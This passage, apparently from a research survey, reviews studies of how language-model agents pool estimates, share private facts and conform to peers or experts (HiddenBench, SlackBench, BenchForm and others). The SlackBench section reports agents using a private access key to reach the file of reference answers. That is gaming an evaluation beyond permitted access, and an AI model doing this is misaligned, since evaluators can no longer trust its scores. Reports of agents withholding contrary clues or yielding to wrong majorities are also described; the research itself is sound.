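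The conclusion assumes that agents count answers without judging them. An agent that recognised a sound argument would give more weight to right answers than to wrong ones. In one test, Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right, and accuracy after five rounds on formal logic rose from 50% to 68%. No real system can do this without knowing the answers. Versions that nudged agents toward the majority reached about 76% on average with Qwen, slightly less than a plain vote.

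Debate sometimes beat voting. When the Qwen agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, their accuracy on medical questions was 84.2% with debate and 82.4% with a vote. Debate among three copies also did much better than a vote in Du and colleagues' earlier arithmetic test. In Choi's arithmetic test, by contrast, a vote among five copies was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% after two rounds of open debate. The studies used different models and different numbers of copies, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

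The study shows why a researcher running a thread must include a vote or an average of the first answers. Choi's agents all saw the same question and none had private information, so the study doesn't show that talk is useless in threads. In a hidden profile, a vote on the first answers will usually be wrong, and the members can correct it only by sharing what they know.

### Pooling different models or repeated samples

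Researchers can pool answers without discussion between models by asking one model many times or several models once. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, compared the two methods. The researchers asked three models that can read images to estimate the weights of people, the weights of small objects and the prices of products, using 100 pictures for each task. No model saw another's answer. For the two weight tasks, the researchers collected 75 answers per picture from each model, at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

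Repeated sampling from one model cost more and reduced the error only slightly. Those samples have highly correlated errors because each one repeats the model's bias. No method tested did better than taking the median of one answer from each model at temperature zero. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so the median was closer to the true weight than any single model's estimates.

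The median of the three models beat 68% of individual guesses on average. That is a fairly low bar, since the middle of three numbers can never be the furthest from the truth. The estimates could also be poor. For product prices, the median's average error was 88% of the true price when the models were given only the picture, and 45% when they were also given the product's title. A single model sometimes had a lower error than the median, but no model was best on every task. The study therefore supports using different models when nobody knows in advance which one to trust, but it covered only three models and three visual tasks, so it doesn't show how many models are enough.

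### Measuring how far an agent moves

Written as a formula, an agent's weight on peers is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (peers' estimate − first estimate)

If A starts at 100, reads that its peers estimate 140, and ends at 130, its weight on peers is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means A ignored its peers, 1 means it adopted their number, and a negative weight means it moved away from them. Psychologists call this ratio the weight of advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the ratio tells us more than the distance between the final estimate and the advice, because someone who started close to the advice may end up close to it without having moved.

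The ratio depends on what the researcher takes as the peers' estimate. A should end at 108.3, which gives a weight of 0.33 if the peers' estimate is the average of B and E, and 0.26 if it is the average of all four posts. A researcher who chooses between these after seeing the results could make the same agent look more or less stubborn.

The ratio is also unreliable when an agent already nearly agrees with its peers. An agent that starts at 139, reads 140 and ends at 142 has a weight of 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares two remedies. One drops every case with a gap below five units and clips the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1, which hides agents that moved away from the advice. The other fits a single weight to all the cases together, so that each case counts in proportion to the square of its gap. If an agent moves 20 tickets across a gap of 40 in one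 run and 4 tickets across a gap of 4 in another, the average of the two ratios is 0.75, but the fitted weight is 0.50 because the small gap hardly counts.

When an agent reads two predictions and has none of its own, there is no first estimate to use. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, had ChatGPT-4 combine pairs of predictions and calculated the weight on each from its distance to the final answer. For B's 140 beside A's 100, the formula is

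distance from A / (distance from A + distance from B)

Final answers of 130 and 160 both give B a weight of 0.75, but 160 is higher than both predictions, so a researcher should check for such cases separately. Feng and colleagues also asked the model how much it trusted each source. When both sources had made large errors, labelling a prediction "human" lowered its actual weight by 1.5 points out of 100 compared with leaving it unlabelled, but did not significantly change the model's stated trust. Asking agents how much they relied on a peer is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their reliance.

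For a thread with many posts, the experimenter can use regression to find a weight for each, by running the thread many times with different numbers and finding the weights that best predict the final estimate. If B's survey comes out 10 tickets higher and the final estimate rises by 6, the survey has a weight of 0.6. Plain averaging of the five posts gives it the same weight, but the ideal is 0.17. Regression can't divide that 0.6 among B, C and D, because their posts always match. To separate their weights, the experimenter has to script some runs in which C posts a different number or says nothing.

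### Measuring accuracy and confidence

Experimenters should measure an agent's error against both the truth and the ideal estimate. An agent that averages the five posts forecasts 126. If 126 tickets arrive, its error against the truth is zero, but its forecast is still 17.7 tickets away from the ideal. Over many runs, the agent's average squared error against the truth equals the ideal's own average squared error, which no agent could avoid, plus the average squared distance between the agent's forecast and the ideal. For plain averaging, the total is 164, of which 67 is unavoidable and 97 comes from giving the copies too much weight. The distance from the ideal is the better measure of how well an agent combined its information, because it excludes error due to chance.

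Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the newcomer treats the five posts as five separate sources and weights them by precision, it understates its standard error, so its 95% intervals contain the truth only about 86% of the time.

Researchers often use AUROC to measure whether an agent is at least less confident when it is wrong. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher stated uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *PropUQ-MAS* that in a chain of agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B, the last agent's stated uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.505 on school mathematics problems, about the same as guessing. Even a high AUROC wouldn't show that an agent is well calibrated. An agent that states 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one has a perfect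 AUROC of 1, yet is badly overconfident when wrong.

### More realistic formats

In PeopleJoin, Jhamtani et al. have an agent search for missing information in synthetic organisations. Each of the agent's colleagues is a simulated user with one table from a database, though some tables are split between two people and some colleagues can only say who else to ask. The agent has a directory with vague hints about who knows what, and it can message one person at a time. The researchers removed a table from each organisation, so that in 9% of the 500 tasks the right response is that nobody has the answer.

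The best agent, running on GPT-4-turbo, scored 54.8 out of 100. Sending the user's question once to everybody scored 34.6, and asking nobody scored 19.2. The researchers also know whom the agent should have contacted. It reached 89% of the people it needed, but only 61% of those it contacted were necessary. It did worst, at 38.0, when it had to follow a referral from one colleague to another. These models are now old, and current ones might score much higher.

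PeopleJoin doesn't measure how agents weigh conflicting estimates. No two colleagues in these tasks have the same document, and the benchmark doesn't model how reliable each colleague is. All conversations are between two parties, so no colleague can copy what another has posted in a channel.

*SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite emphasis, giving an agent many messages to read but nobody to question. The messages come from a Slack workspace where people and coding agents carried out research projects together. It has 15 channels with about 3,000 messages, linked to code and documents. Humans wrote about 35% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%. The agent is asked 140 questions, such as when two colleagues last met or which member of the team is avoiding work. Some questions rest on a false premise, which the agent should point out.

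The best system, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 4 Argon, scored 80.25%. Three researchers who could use AI tools averaged 84.5%, with a margin of error that included the best system's score. Most agents scored below 66%. Some found a plausible answer in one channel and never checked whether a later message in another channel had made it out of date. Others assumed the person who sent the most messages was the main contributor, although a colleague had done the harder work. During development, a few agents used a private access key to find the file of reference answers. Anyone who gives the agents in a thread real tools should therefore store the ground truth where those tools can't reach it.

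Agents in SlackBench can read the workspace but not post in it, so the benchmark measures how well they can reconstruct what happened in a finished thread. It can't measure whether they would share what they know, influence their colleagues or yield to them.

### A complete experiment on the ticket thread

A small experiment can test whether an agent gives B's survey more weight when others repeat it. The tested agent takes A's place. The experiment leaves out E so that all the peers post the same number and there is no need to average their estimates.

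For each case, the experimenter draws a true number of tickets from a wide range and tells the agent that every number in that range is equally likely. The experimenter then generates the log and the survey with standard errors of 10 and 20, and keeps only the cases in which the two differ by at least 20 tickets, about 37% of draws. The agent reads its log and posts a first estimate. It then reads B's post and zero, two or four relays of that post, and gives a final estimate with a standard error.

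The relays vary in two other ways. Half of them name B's survey as their source, and the rest give only the number. Half come from agents that read B's post directly, and the rest have passed through three agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's version. Agents write these messages beforehand, and the experimenter discards any in which the number has changed, so that only the wording differs.

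The number of copies, the labelling and the number of steps give eight conditions. A ninth has no copies, and in a tenth the agent sees only its own first answer and has to reconsider it. Three simple ways of reading the thread predict different weights on B's number:

| Copies | Ideal | Treats every post as a new survey | Averages all numbers equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
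| 2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

When the relays don't name their source, the agent can't be sure that they are copies, but the ideal weight hardly changes. If the agent initially thought copying and separate surveys equally likely, the ideal weight with two copies is at most about 0.21, even if all the agents round to the nearest ten. The change is small because separate surveys would rarely give the same number three times.

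The number of runs depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. Suppose that weights vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that a difference of 0.1 between two conditions would matter. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real one. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the bell curve, so each condition needs

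2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² / 0.1² ≈ 141 runs

The ten conditions need about 1,410 runs in total, an average of 141 each, to detect the extra weight agents would give a copied survey result if they only partly discounted the copies. If they treated two copies as two new surveys, that weight would rise by 0.23, and about 27 runs per condition would be enough to detect it.

It is harder to test whether naming the source reduces the effect of extra copies, because the test compares two differences. Detecting a change of 0.1 in that effect takes about 282 runs for each combination of labelling and number of copies. The experiment already includes that many if the researcher combines the one-step and three-step versions.

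Each of the 141 runs in a condition should use a different case, since repeating one case would only show how the model handles one pair of numbers, but the same 141 cases can be used in every condition. If an agent's weights on the same case in two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, comparing them case by case would halve the number of cases needed, to about 71.

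## Do agents share the facts that only they hold?

Agents often don't share the facts that only they hold. In HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions built to test this, agents whose group collectively held all the necessary facts chose the right answer 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

### How a hidden profile works

Suppose agents A, B and E have to choose one of three help-desk programs, Red, Blue and Green. Each advantage of a program adds a point and each drawback subtracts one. All three agents know five advantages of Red and one of Green. Each agent also knows one drawback of Red and one advantage of Blue that the other two don't know.

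| Facts that an agent has | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared facts only | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared facts and its own | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus one other agent's | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All the facts | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Before they talk, all three agents prefer Red, so they would vote unanimously for the wrong program. If they then post their preferences or repeat Red's known advantages, nobody learns anything new about the programs. Blue comes out ahead only once they have posted all six private facts in the channel, and if one is missing, Red and Blue tie.

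As in *TeamGym*, the group is compared with a single agent that has all the facts. If that agent picks Blue and a group of its copies picks Red, something went wrong in the group's exchange. The copies may have kept their facts to themselves, failed to ask for the others' facts, or ignored what the others posted.

According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), these tasks are hard for human groups because people mention shared facts more often than private ones and prefer to share facts that support the option they already favour. That preference alone would make the group choosing a program fail, because every private fact counts against Red or for its rival.

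### What HiddenBench found

In one task from HiddenBench, which Li and colleagues introduced, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. The facts they share make West City and East Town look well prepared, and include a mudslide on the walking trails to North Hill. One leader also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. Each fact is of little use without its partner, so no leader has an obvious reason to think their own fact is important.

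Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks and adapted five from studies of people. They also had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more, and kept 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them. The researchers did not tell the agents that their information differed. They ran 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families ten times on each task and recorded the share of agents that chose correctly.

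| Group | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro gained the most from talking, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing. The 96 human participants chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes and earned money for right answers. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between their first answers and what people achieved with all the facts, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1. But groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 88.9% in another test on three tasks, so whether people do better than agents depends on the model.

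Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three tasks was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, though with so few tasks the final drop may be due to chance. Asking the agents to cooperate or to reason step by step left accuracy between 20% and 24%. Telling them that their information might differ raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

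Talking improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. Some decline is expected, because each additional agent holds another necessary fact. If every fact has an 80% chance of reaching the channel, three agents will assemble the full set 51% of the time and seven agents only 21%. The decline wasn't steady, since groups of six did better than groups of five, and there were only five tasks for each size above four.

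### Where the facts get lost

Li and colleagues tested whether agents could use the facts once they were shared. On 18 tasks, the researchers added everything each agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Gemini-2.5-Flash had averaged 55.0% on the whole benchmark, so its gain there would be smaller. Both models nearly always found the answer once the facts were in the channel, which suggests that they had failed earlier because the agents didn't share what they knew.

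HiddenBench's instructions contribute to that failure. An agent receives its shared and private facts in one shuffled list that doesn't mark the private ones, and it has to keep each message to one or two sentences. In the evacuation task, a leader that posts one of its eight facts at random has a one in eight chance of posting the private one. The agents have no reason to hide facts, unlike traders who could profit from a private signal.

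The evidence that agents fail to ask for missing facts is weaker. Li and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the better models noticed new information ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked about what was missing, while weaker models agreed on East Town before the private facts came out. These are examples rather than counts, so they don't show how much asking matters. Agents also have little reason to question their peers if they don't know that those peers have different facts. The PeopleJoin agent did know that its colleagues had information it lacked.

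Some models also lose track of facts that agents have already posted. Li and colleagues added a "secretary" agent that summarised in every round what the others had disclosed. This raised GPT-4.1 only to 24.1%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash to 71.3%. The secretary could only summarise facts already in the channel, so the Gemini agents had probably been posting many of the facts they needed without using them well.

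In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend an option in each round and let them post one private clue. They measured how often the posted clues were enough to settle the answer and, separately, how often the team then got it right. GPT-4o-mini posted enough clues more often than the reasoning models, which think in writing before they answer, but it used them less well. The reasoning models tended to post clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the correct one, the same preference that *Bringing Everyone to the Table* describes in people. GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion, though it was the weaker model.

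Agents can also hide their disagreement. Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for its answer in private as well as in public, and counted how often an agent that disagreed with the majority publicly gave the majority's answer. Call that rate c. Let a be how often such an agent's private answer switches too, and γ (gamma) the net rate at which agents that state their own view move to the right answer after seeing dissent. In their model, a small minority with the right answer is multiplied each round by

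1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The minority therefore grows only if c is below γ / (γ + a). With γ at 0.6 and a at 0.5, discussion can overturn a wrong majority if agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

As c rose relative to this limit, discussion helped less on HiddenBench, the researchers' own task and a medical task, but the pattern was unclear on a fourth. Forcing agents to always state the majority's answer nearly removed the benefit of discussion. Forcing them to always state their own answer helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. Teams also recovered from wrong majorities more often than the model predicted, and these recoveries happened when agents posted their private clues to the channel. Stating disagreement seems to help less than posting the fact behind it.

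Exchanging the facts doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, with their internal reasoning switched off, on 180 planning tasks. A plan's score is its value as a percentage of the best possible plan's, and an infeasible plan scores zero. In 60 of the tasks, three agents divide ten jobs among themselves, and each sees only its own time and equipment and part of the common budget. On these tasks, groups of GPT-5.1 scored 95.5 when every member saw everything, but splitting the information lowered their score to 80.3.

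In another version, the agents could use a solver that computes the best plan from what they currently believe. The solver's last plans would have scored 96.7, so the GPT-5.1 agents' beliefs were almost correct. But the agents never adopted the solver's plan exactly, and the plans they submitted averaged 76.1.

The form of the information also matters. Two GPT-5.1 agents planning a menu from numerical ratings scored one point less than a single agent that had all the information, but they scored 35 points less when they had to work from partial written descriptions of the guests.

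Discussion can also catch mistakes in reasoning. With the solver available, groups of GPT-4.1-mini agents scored 68.0 on the job tasks when the information was split among them, while a single agent with all the information scored 44.8. In one example, a single agent worked out that its plan needed seven hours from a worker who had only six, then submitted it anyway. In the group, agents rejected proposals that broke the limits.

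### Larger models and reasoning models

Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. The GPT-5 models did little better in groups than GPT-4.1-mini. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) give HiddenBench results for more recent models. Larger models do somewhat better in groups, but much of their extra ability goes unused. From the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 32-billion-parameter one, accuracy with all the facts rises from 27% to 83%, but accuracy after a discussion in fixed order rises only from 9% to 28%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reaches 95% with all the facts and 43% after discussion.

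Reasoning can make discussion less helpful. When Mansuri and colleagues switched it off in the same models, discussion helped more, and agents were less likely to adopt the majority's answer in private. Reasoning doesn't hurt every model, though, since Gemini-2.5-Pro reasons before answering and did best in Li's tests.

### What helps, and at what cost

Li and colleagues tried a short protocol on the same 18 tasks. For two rounds, each agent posts one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the evidence and votes. Accuracy rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Forced disclosure, which puts all the facts in the channel after one message from each agent, produced higher accuracy with both models.

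In forced disclosure, the researchers added the facts themselves, so it doesn't test whether agents would list their facts if ordered to. The closest test of that is the instruction to share everything, under which GPT-4.1 reached 46.7% on three tasks. The limit of one or two sentences may have made the instruction less effective.

Dissent is a less dependable remedy. Telling one agent in four to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. In human groups, using a language model as a facilitator has had a modest effect. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups disclosed an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate without a facilitator and 2.3 when the model facilitated the group as a whole.

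Babu and colleagues built Consilience, a system in which a controller decides which agent speaks next and about what. After each message, every agent gives its probability for each option. The controller uses these probabilities and the transcript to compute a score, which improves when agents agree and new evidence appears, and worsens when agents repeat themselves or become confident too early. It then chooses one of four requests. Two go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, asking it to challenge the leading option or to explain its disagreement. The other two go to the agent that has spoken least, asking it for a new fact or for evidence in general.

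Before posting, the controller tries out all four requests. If its choice scores worse than the best by more than a set threshold, it switches to the best. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses earlier discussions to guarantee how often the first choice will pass. The guarantee applies to the controller's own score for a single step, so it doesn't ensure that the final answer is right.

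Across 12 models on HiddenBench, agents averaged 83% with a controller that used simple fixed rules, 26% when they discussed in a fixed order, and 70% when they had all the facts but didn't talk. Removing any one of the four requests lowered the score by less than five points on average, so most of the gain may come from something the requests have in common. This could be the prompt, which lists each agent's private facts under a heading that marks them as visible only to that agent, and includes an instruction to share relevant evidence. HiddenBench's own prompts have no such heading. If the fixed-order discussions used those prompts, the heading could explain much of the difference.

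Trying out the requests also takes many calls to a language model. With four agents, each trial requires one message, four new sets of probabilities and one evaluation, and each message the controller keeps takes about 24 calls. Without the trials, the same rules averaged 82% on the same models, so the trials seem to add little accuracy.

Babu and colleagues did not compare Consilience with telling every agent to list its private facts, which would take four messages. Listing is easy in HiddenBench because each agent holds only one or a few such facts. A controller might be worth using where agents hold more facts than their peers could read, but HiddenBench has no such tasks.

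## How much weight do agents give themselves, the majority and the expert?

Agents usually give their peers' views more weight than their own. In one set of five-agent discussions, the four peers together got roughly 60% to 75% of the weight. A unanimous majority can also lead agents to abandon answers that they get right alone, though the rate ranges from under 10% to over 90% depending on the model. But agents give too little weight to a peer who knows more than the rest, even when told who it is.

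### Estimating influence from a live discussion

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of a model, "What kind of person is Noah?" The question had no right answer, and because Noah is fictional, the copies had no facts about him to recall. Each copy was assigned a different stance, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and posted a short message. Over 20 rounds, the copies read each other's messages and wrote new ones. A program trained on tweets then scored how positive each message was, producing a series of scores for each copy.

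The researchers looked for the weights that best predicted each agent's next score. One rule they fitted, Friedkin-Johnsen, ties each agent to its first opinion. An agent's susceptibility, λ, is the share of its next opinion that comes from all the agents' current opinions. Susceptibility averaged 0.82 for GPT-4o mini and 0.98 for Mistral Large, with three other models in between.

Susceptibility is higher than the weight on peers, because the current opinions include the agent's own. Multiplying the average values gives a rough breakdown of where the weight goes in one round:

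| Model | Own first opinion | Own current opinion | Four peers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Mistral Large | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

An agent that treated all five opinions equally would give its four peers a combined weight of 0.80. Every model gave its peers less than that and so favoured itself slightly, including Mistral Large, despite its very high susceptibility.

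The weight an agent gives its first opinion, 1 − λ, matters most in a long thread. If all the agents weighted the current opinions equally, each would end up at that fraction of its original distance from the group's average. The fraction would be 18% for GPT-4o mini agents and 2% for Mistral Large agents, however long they talked.

It's hard to say whether these weights are too high, since the question about Noah had no correct answer. The prompt also told agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, so they may have revised those opinions partly because they were following instructions. And each fit uses little data, estimating 25 influence weights and five susceptibilities from 19 changes of opinion per agent.

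The estimated weights look least stable in a group of five different models. DeepSeek V3 gave Qwen2.5 a weight of 0.76 in a run where the prompt left out its first opinion, and zero in a run that included it. He et al. warn that these results depend on which model started with which stance. To find out whether one model trusts another, a researcher would have to repeat the discussion many times and rotate the stances.

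### A pull toward an unstated belief

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), agents often ended up outside the range of the group's first estimates, which is impossible under the averaging rules. Three copies of a model read the same list of symptoms and gave probabilities for their top five diseases out of 42. Each then read the answer and explanation of only one neighbour in a ring, and revised its own answer five times. In one case, the probability of the right diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any of the three agents' first estimates.

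Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent has an anchor, a belief from its training that keeps pulling on its answer but that it never posts. Their update rule is

next estimate = current estimate + α × (neighbour's estimate − current estimate) + β × (anchor − current estimate)

where α (alpha) is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β (beta) the strength of the anchor's. Suppose that all three agents start at 0.60, and that each has an anchor of 0.95 and a β of 0.34. Their neighbours have no effect, since everyone agrees, but the agents still move to 0.72 after one round and 0.91 after five.

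The researchers can't observe the anchor, so they infer it from how estimates change. A regression gives β and the product of β and the anchor, and dividing that product by β gives the anchor. The result is unreliable when β is close to zero.

A model with hidden anchors can fit almost any discussion, because it has more numbers to adjust. So Pokharel and Dantu fitted it to two runs of a case and tested it on a third. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the agents' changes that each rule predicted. A negative value means the rule did worse than always predicting the average change.

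| Model | R², best averaging rule | R², hidden anchor | Runs where the right answer rose more than 0.10 above the starting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.44 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | −0.94 | 27% |

Only the Llama results clearly support the hidden anchor. The anchor's estimated strength was similar in all three models, between 0.34 and 0.36, but Llama's anchors usually lay well outside the range of the first estimates, while the other models' mostly lay near it. The distant anchors didn't make Llama more accurate. Its groups favoured the right disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

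The agents in the ring may instead have treated their neighbours' agreement as independent confirmation, although they all had the same symptoms and their agreement was weak evidence at best. An ideal reasoner also moves outside the starting range when it reads independent evidence for what it already believes, as with the two reports that are each right 70% of the time and together justify an estimate of 84.5%. The test on a third run doesn't rule out this explanation, because a habit of becoming more confident whenever a neighbour agrees could also carry over from one run to the next.

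He and colleagues found that most discussions fit the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, which is the special case of the hidden-anchor rule in which the anchor is the agent's first opinion. The apparent conflict between the two findings is therefore about where the anchor lies. Pokharel and Dantu argue that this varies between models, but the questions differ too. A model has no belief about Noah from its training, so only the stance in its prompt can anchor it, whereas its training data includes a great deal about COVID. Nobody has yet fitted both rules to the same model on both kinds of question, which would show how much each difference matters.

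If agents have hidden anchors, an agent whose anchor is far from its answer would drift toward that anchor whatever its peers said. This is another reason for researchers to include the control in which an agent rereads only its own answer.

### When every peer gives the same wrong answer

Weng and colleagues built BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, and tested 11 models from 2024 and earlier on it. When all six scripted peers gave a wrong answer, the largest model from each of five series answered incorrectly on an average of 23.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The rate was 10.0% for Llama3.1-405B and 39.7% for Gemma2-27B.

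To judge these rates, we also need to know how often each model corrects its own mistakes when its peers are right.

| Model | Own mistakes corrected when peers are right | Own right answers lost when peers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9% | 14.7% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0% | 9.2% |

Qwen2-7B nearly always copied its peers, so it was about as accurate as they were. Llama3.1-70B gave them almost no weight. The two models in between followed their peers' right answers about twice as often as their wrong ones. This could reflect good judgement, or the models could have yielded whenever they were unsure, which would produce the same pattern because a model is probably less sure on questions it gets wrong.

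The September 2026 study *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 3 to 72 billion parameters, alongside seven scripted peers. The peers gave only a letter as their answer, without reasons. The study kept only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, and counted a response as conformity only if the model switched to the majority's answer. On average, the models switched 13.3% of the time. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, switched 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%.

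The models conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. This is roughly what they should do, because an agent that is often wrong has more to gain from other agents' answers. On a hard task, some of a model's correct solo answers were probably lucky guesses, and it is reasonable to give up a guess when seven others disagree, even if the guess was right.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering halved the average rate, to 6.7%. Some of this improvement may come from a general resistance to the majority, since *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that reasoning also makes models less likely to accept a correct majority's answer.

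### Who the majority is

In other versions of the experiment, the prompt put the tested model in a group and labelled each peer as a member of the same group or a different one. The groups were based on arbitrary colours, on whether the peer was an AI or a human, or on model family. Without labels, the rate was 13.3%.

| Labels | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
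|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same or different model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Although the colours mean nothing, they had the largest effect of the three. A majority with a different colour from the agent's lost more than two thirds of its influence. Human majorities were the only outsiders that did not clearly lose influence, as their drop from 13.3% to 11.8% was small enough to be due to chance. The models may have treated unlabelled participants as human already.

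Ten of the 12 models conformed more to peers from their own family, but the average increase was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers excluded Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed less under every label. Excluding a model after seeing its results makes this finding less convincing.

If anything, an agent should give less weight to agreement from agents in its own family. They are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is a less useful check on its answer.

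Credentials had a stronger effect than group labels. When the prompt described both the model and its wrong peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited, the model conformed 23.5% of the time. A safety audit has little to do with whether a model can answer a science question, and the prompt was the only evidence that the audit had happened.

Most effects of group labels disappeared with reasoning. The average rate was 8.1% for majorities from the model's own group and 5.6% for other majorities, and neither differed significantly from the 6.7% without labels. The researchers tested the effect of credentials only in the condition without reasoning.

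### One peer with the right answer

Asch found that people conformed much less when one other person gave the right answer. In his 1951 experiments, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own*, a single ally cut the rate from about 32% to 5.5%. The 12 models hardly responded to an ally on average, but this hides a difference between large and small models:

| Correct peers out of seven | Models up to 4B | Models from 7B to 14B | Models from 27B |
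|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Large models resisted the majority's wrong answer more with each additional ally. Smaller ones mostly kept that answer until it was close to losing its majority, as if they were counting votes.

Counting votes can be reasonable when the peers are equally reliable and work independently. Six against one is then strong evidence, and an agent that ignores a lone objector may be reasoning better than Asch's subjects did. But a correct objection made five of the 12 models more likely to accept the wrong answer, which should never happen.

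Labels made this worse. When a wrong majority came from the model's own group and the one correct peer came from the other group, the average conformity rate was 21.4%, compared with 16.7% when nobody objected. The rate rose to 35.8% when the majority had a safety credential and the objector lacked one. These results suggest that if several AI reviewers approve a code change and one person correctly objects, labelling the objector as human could make an agent more likely to approve the change. When the model used reasoning, the extra conformity caused by an objector from the other group largely disappeared, but the researchers didn't repeat the credentials test with reasoning.

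In a real thread, the objector could do more than post a letter and might persuade the agent by explaining what was wrong.

### When the team knows who the expert is

A team with one expert should give that member's answer most of the weight. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of four agents do this. Each agent first answered alone. The four then discussed the question for four rounds, in random order, and each gave a final answer. The majority answer was taken as the team's.

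In two of the tasks, which come from research on human teams, the agents rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a yacht fire. One agent receives NASA's or the US Coast Guard's explanation of each item's usefulness. In a third task, a version of the student president hidden profile, the agents rank four candidates, and one agent has all the hidden facts. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

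The error is the total number of places the items are from their correct positions. A perfect ranking scores zero, and a random ranking of 15 items would score about 75.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

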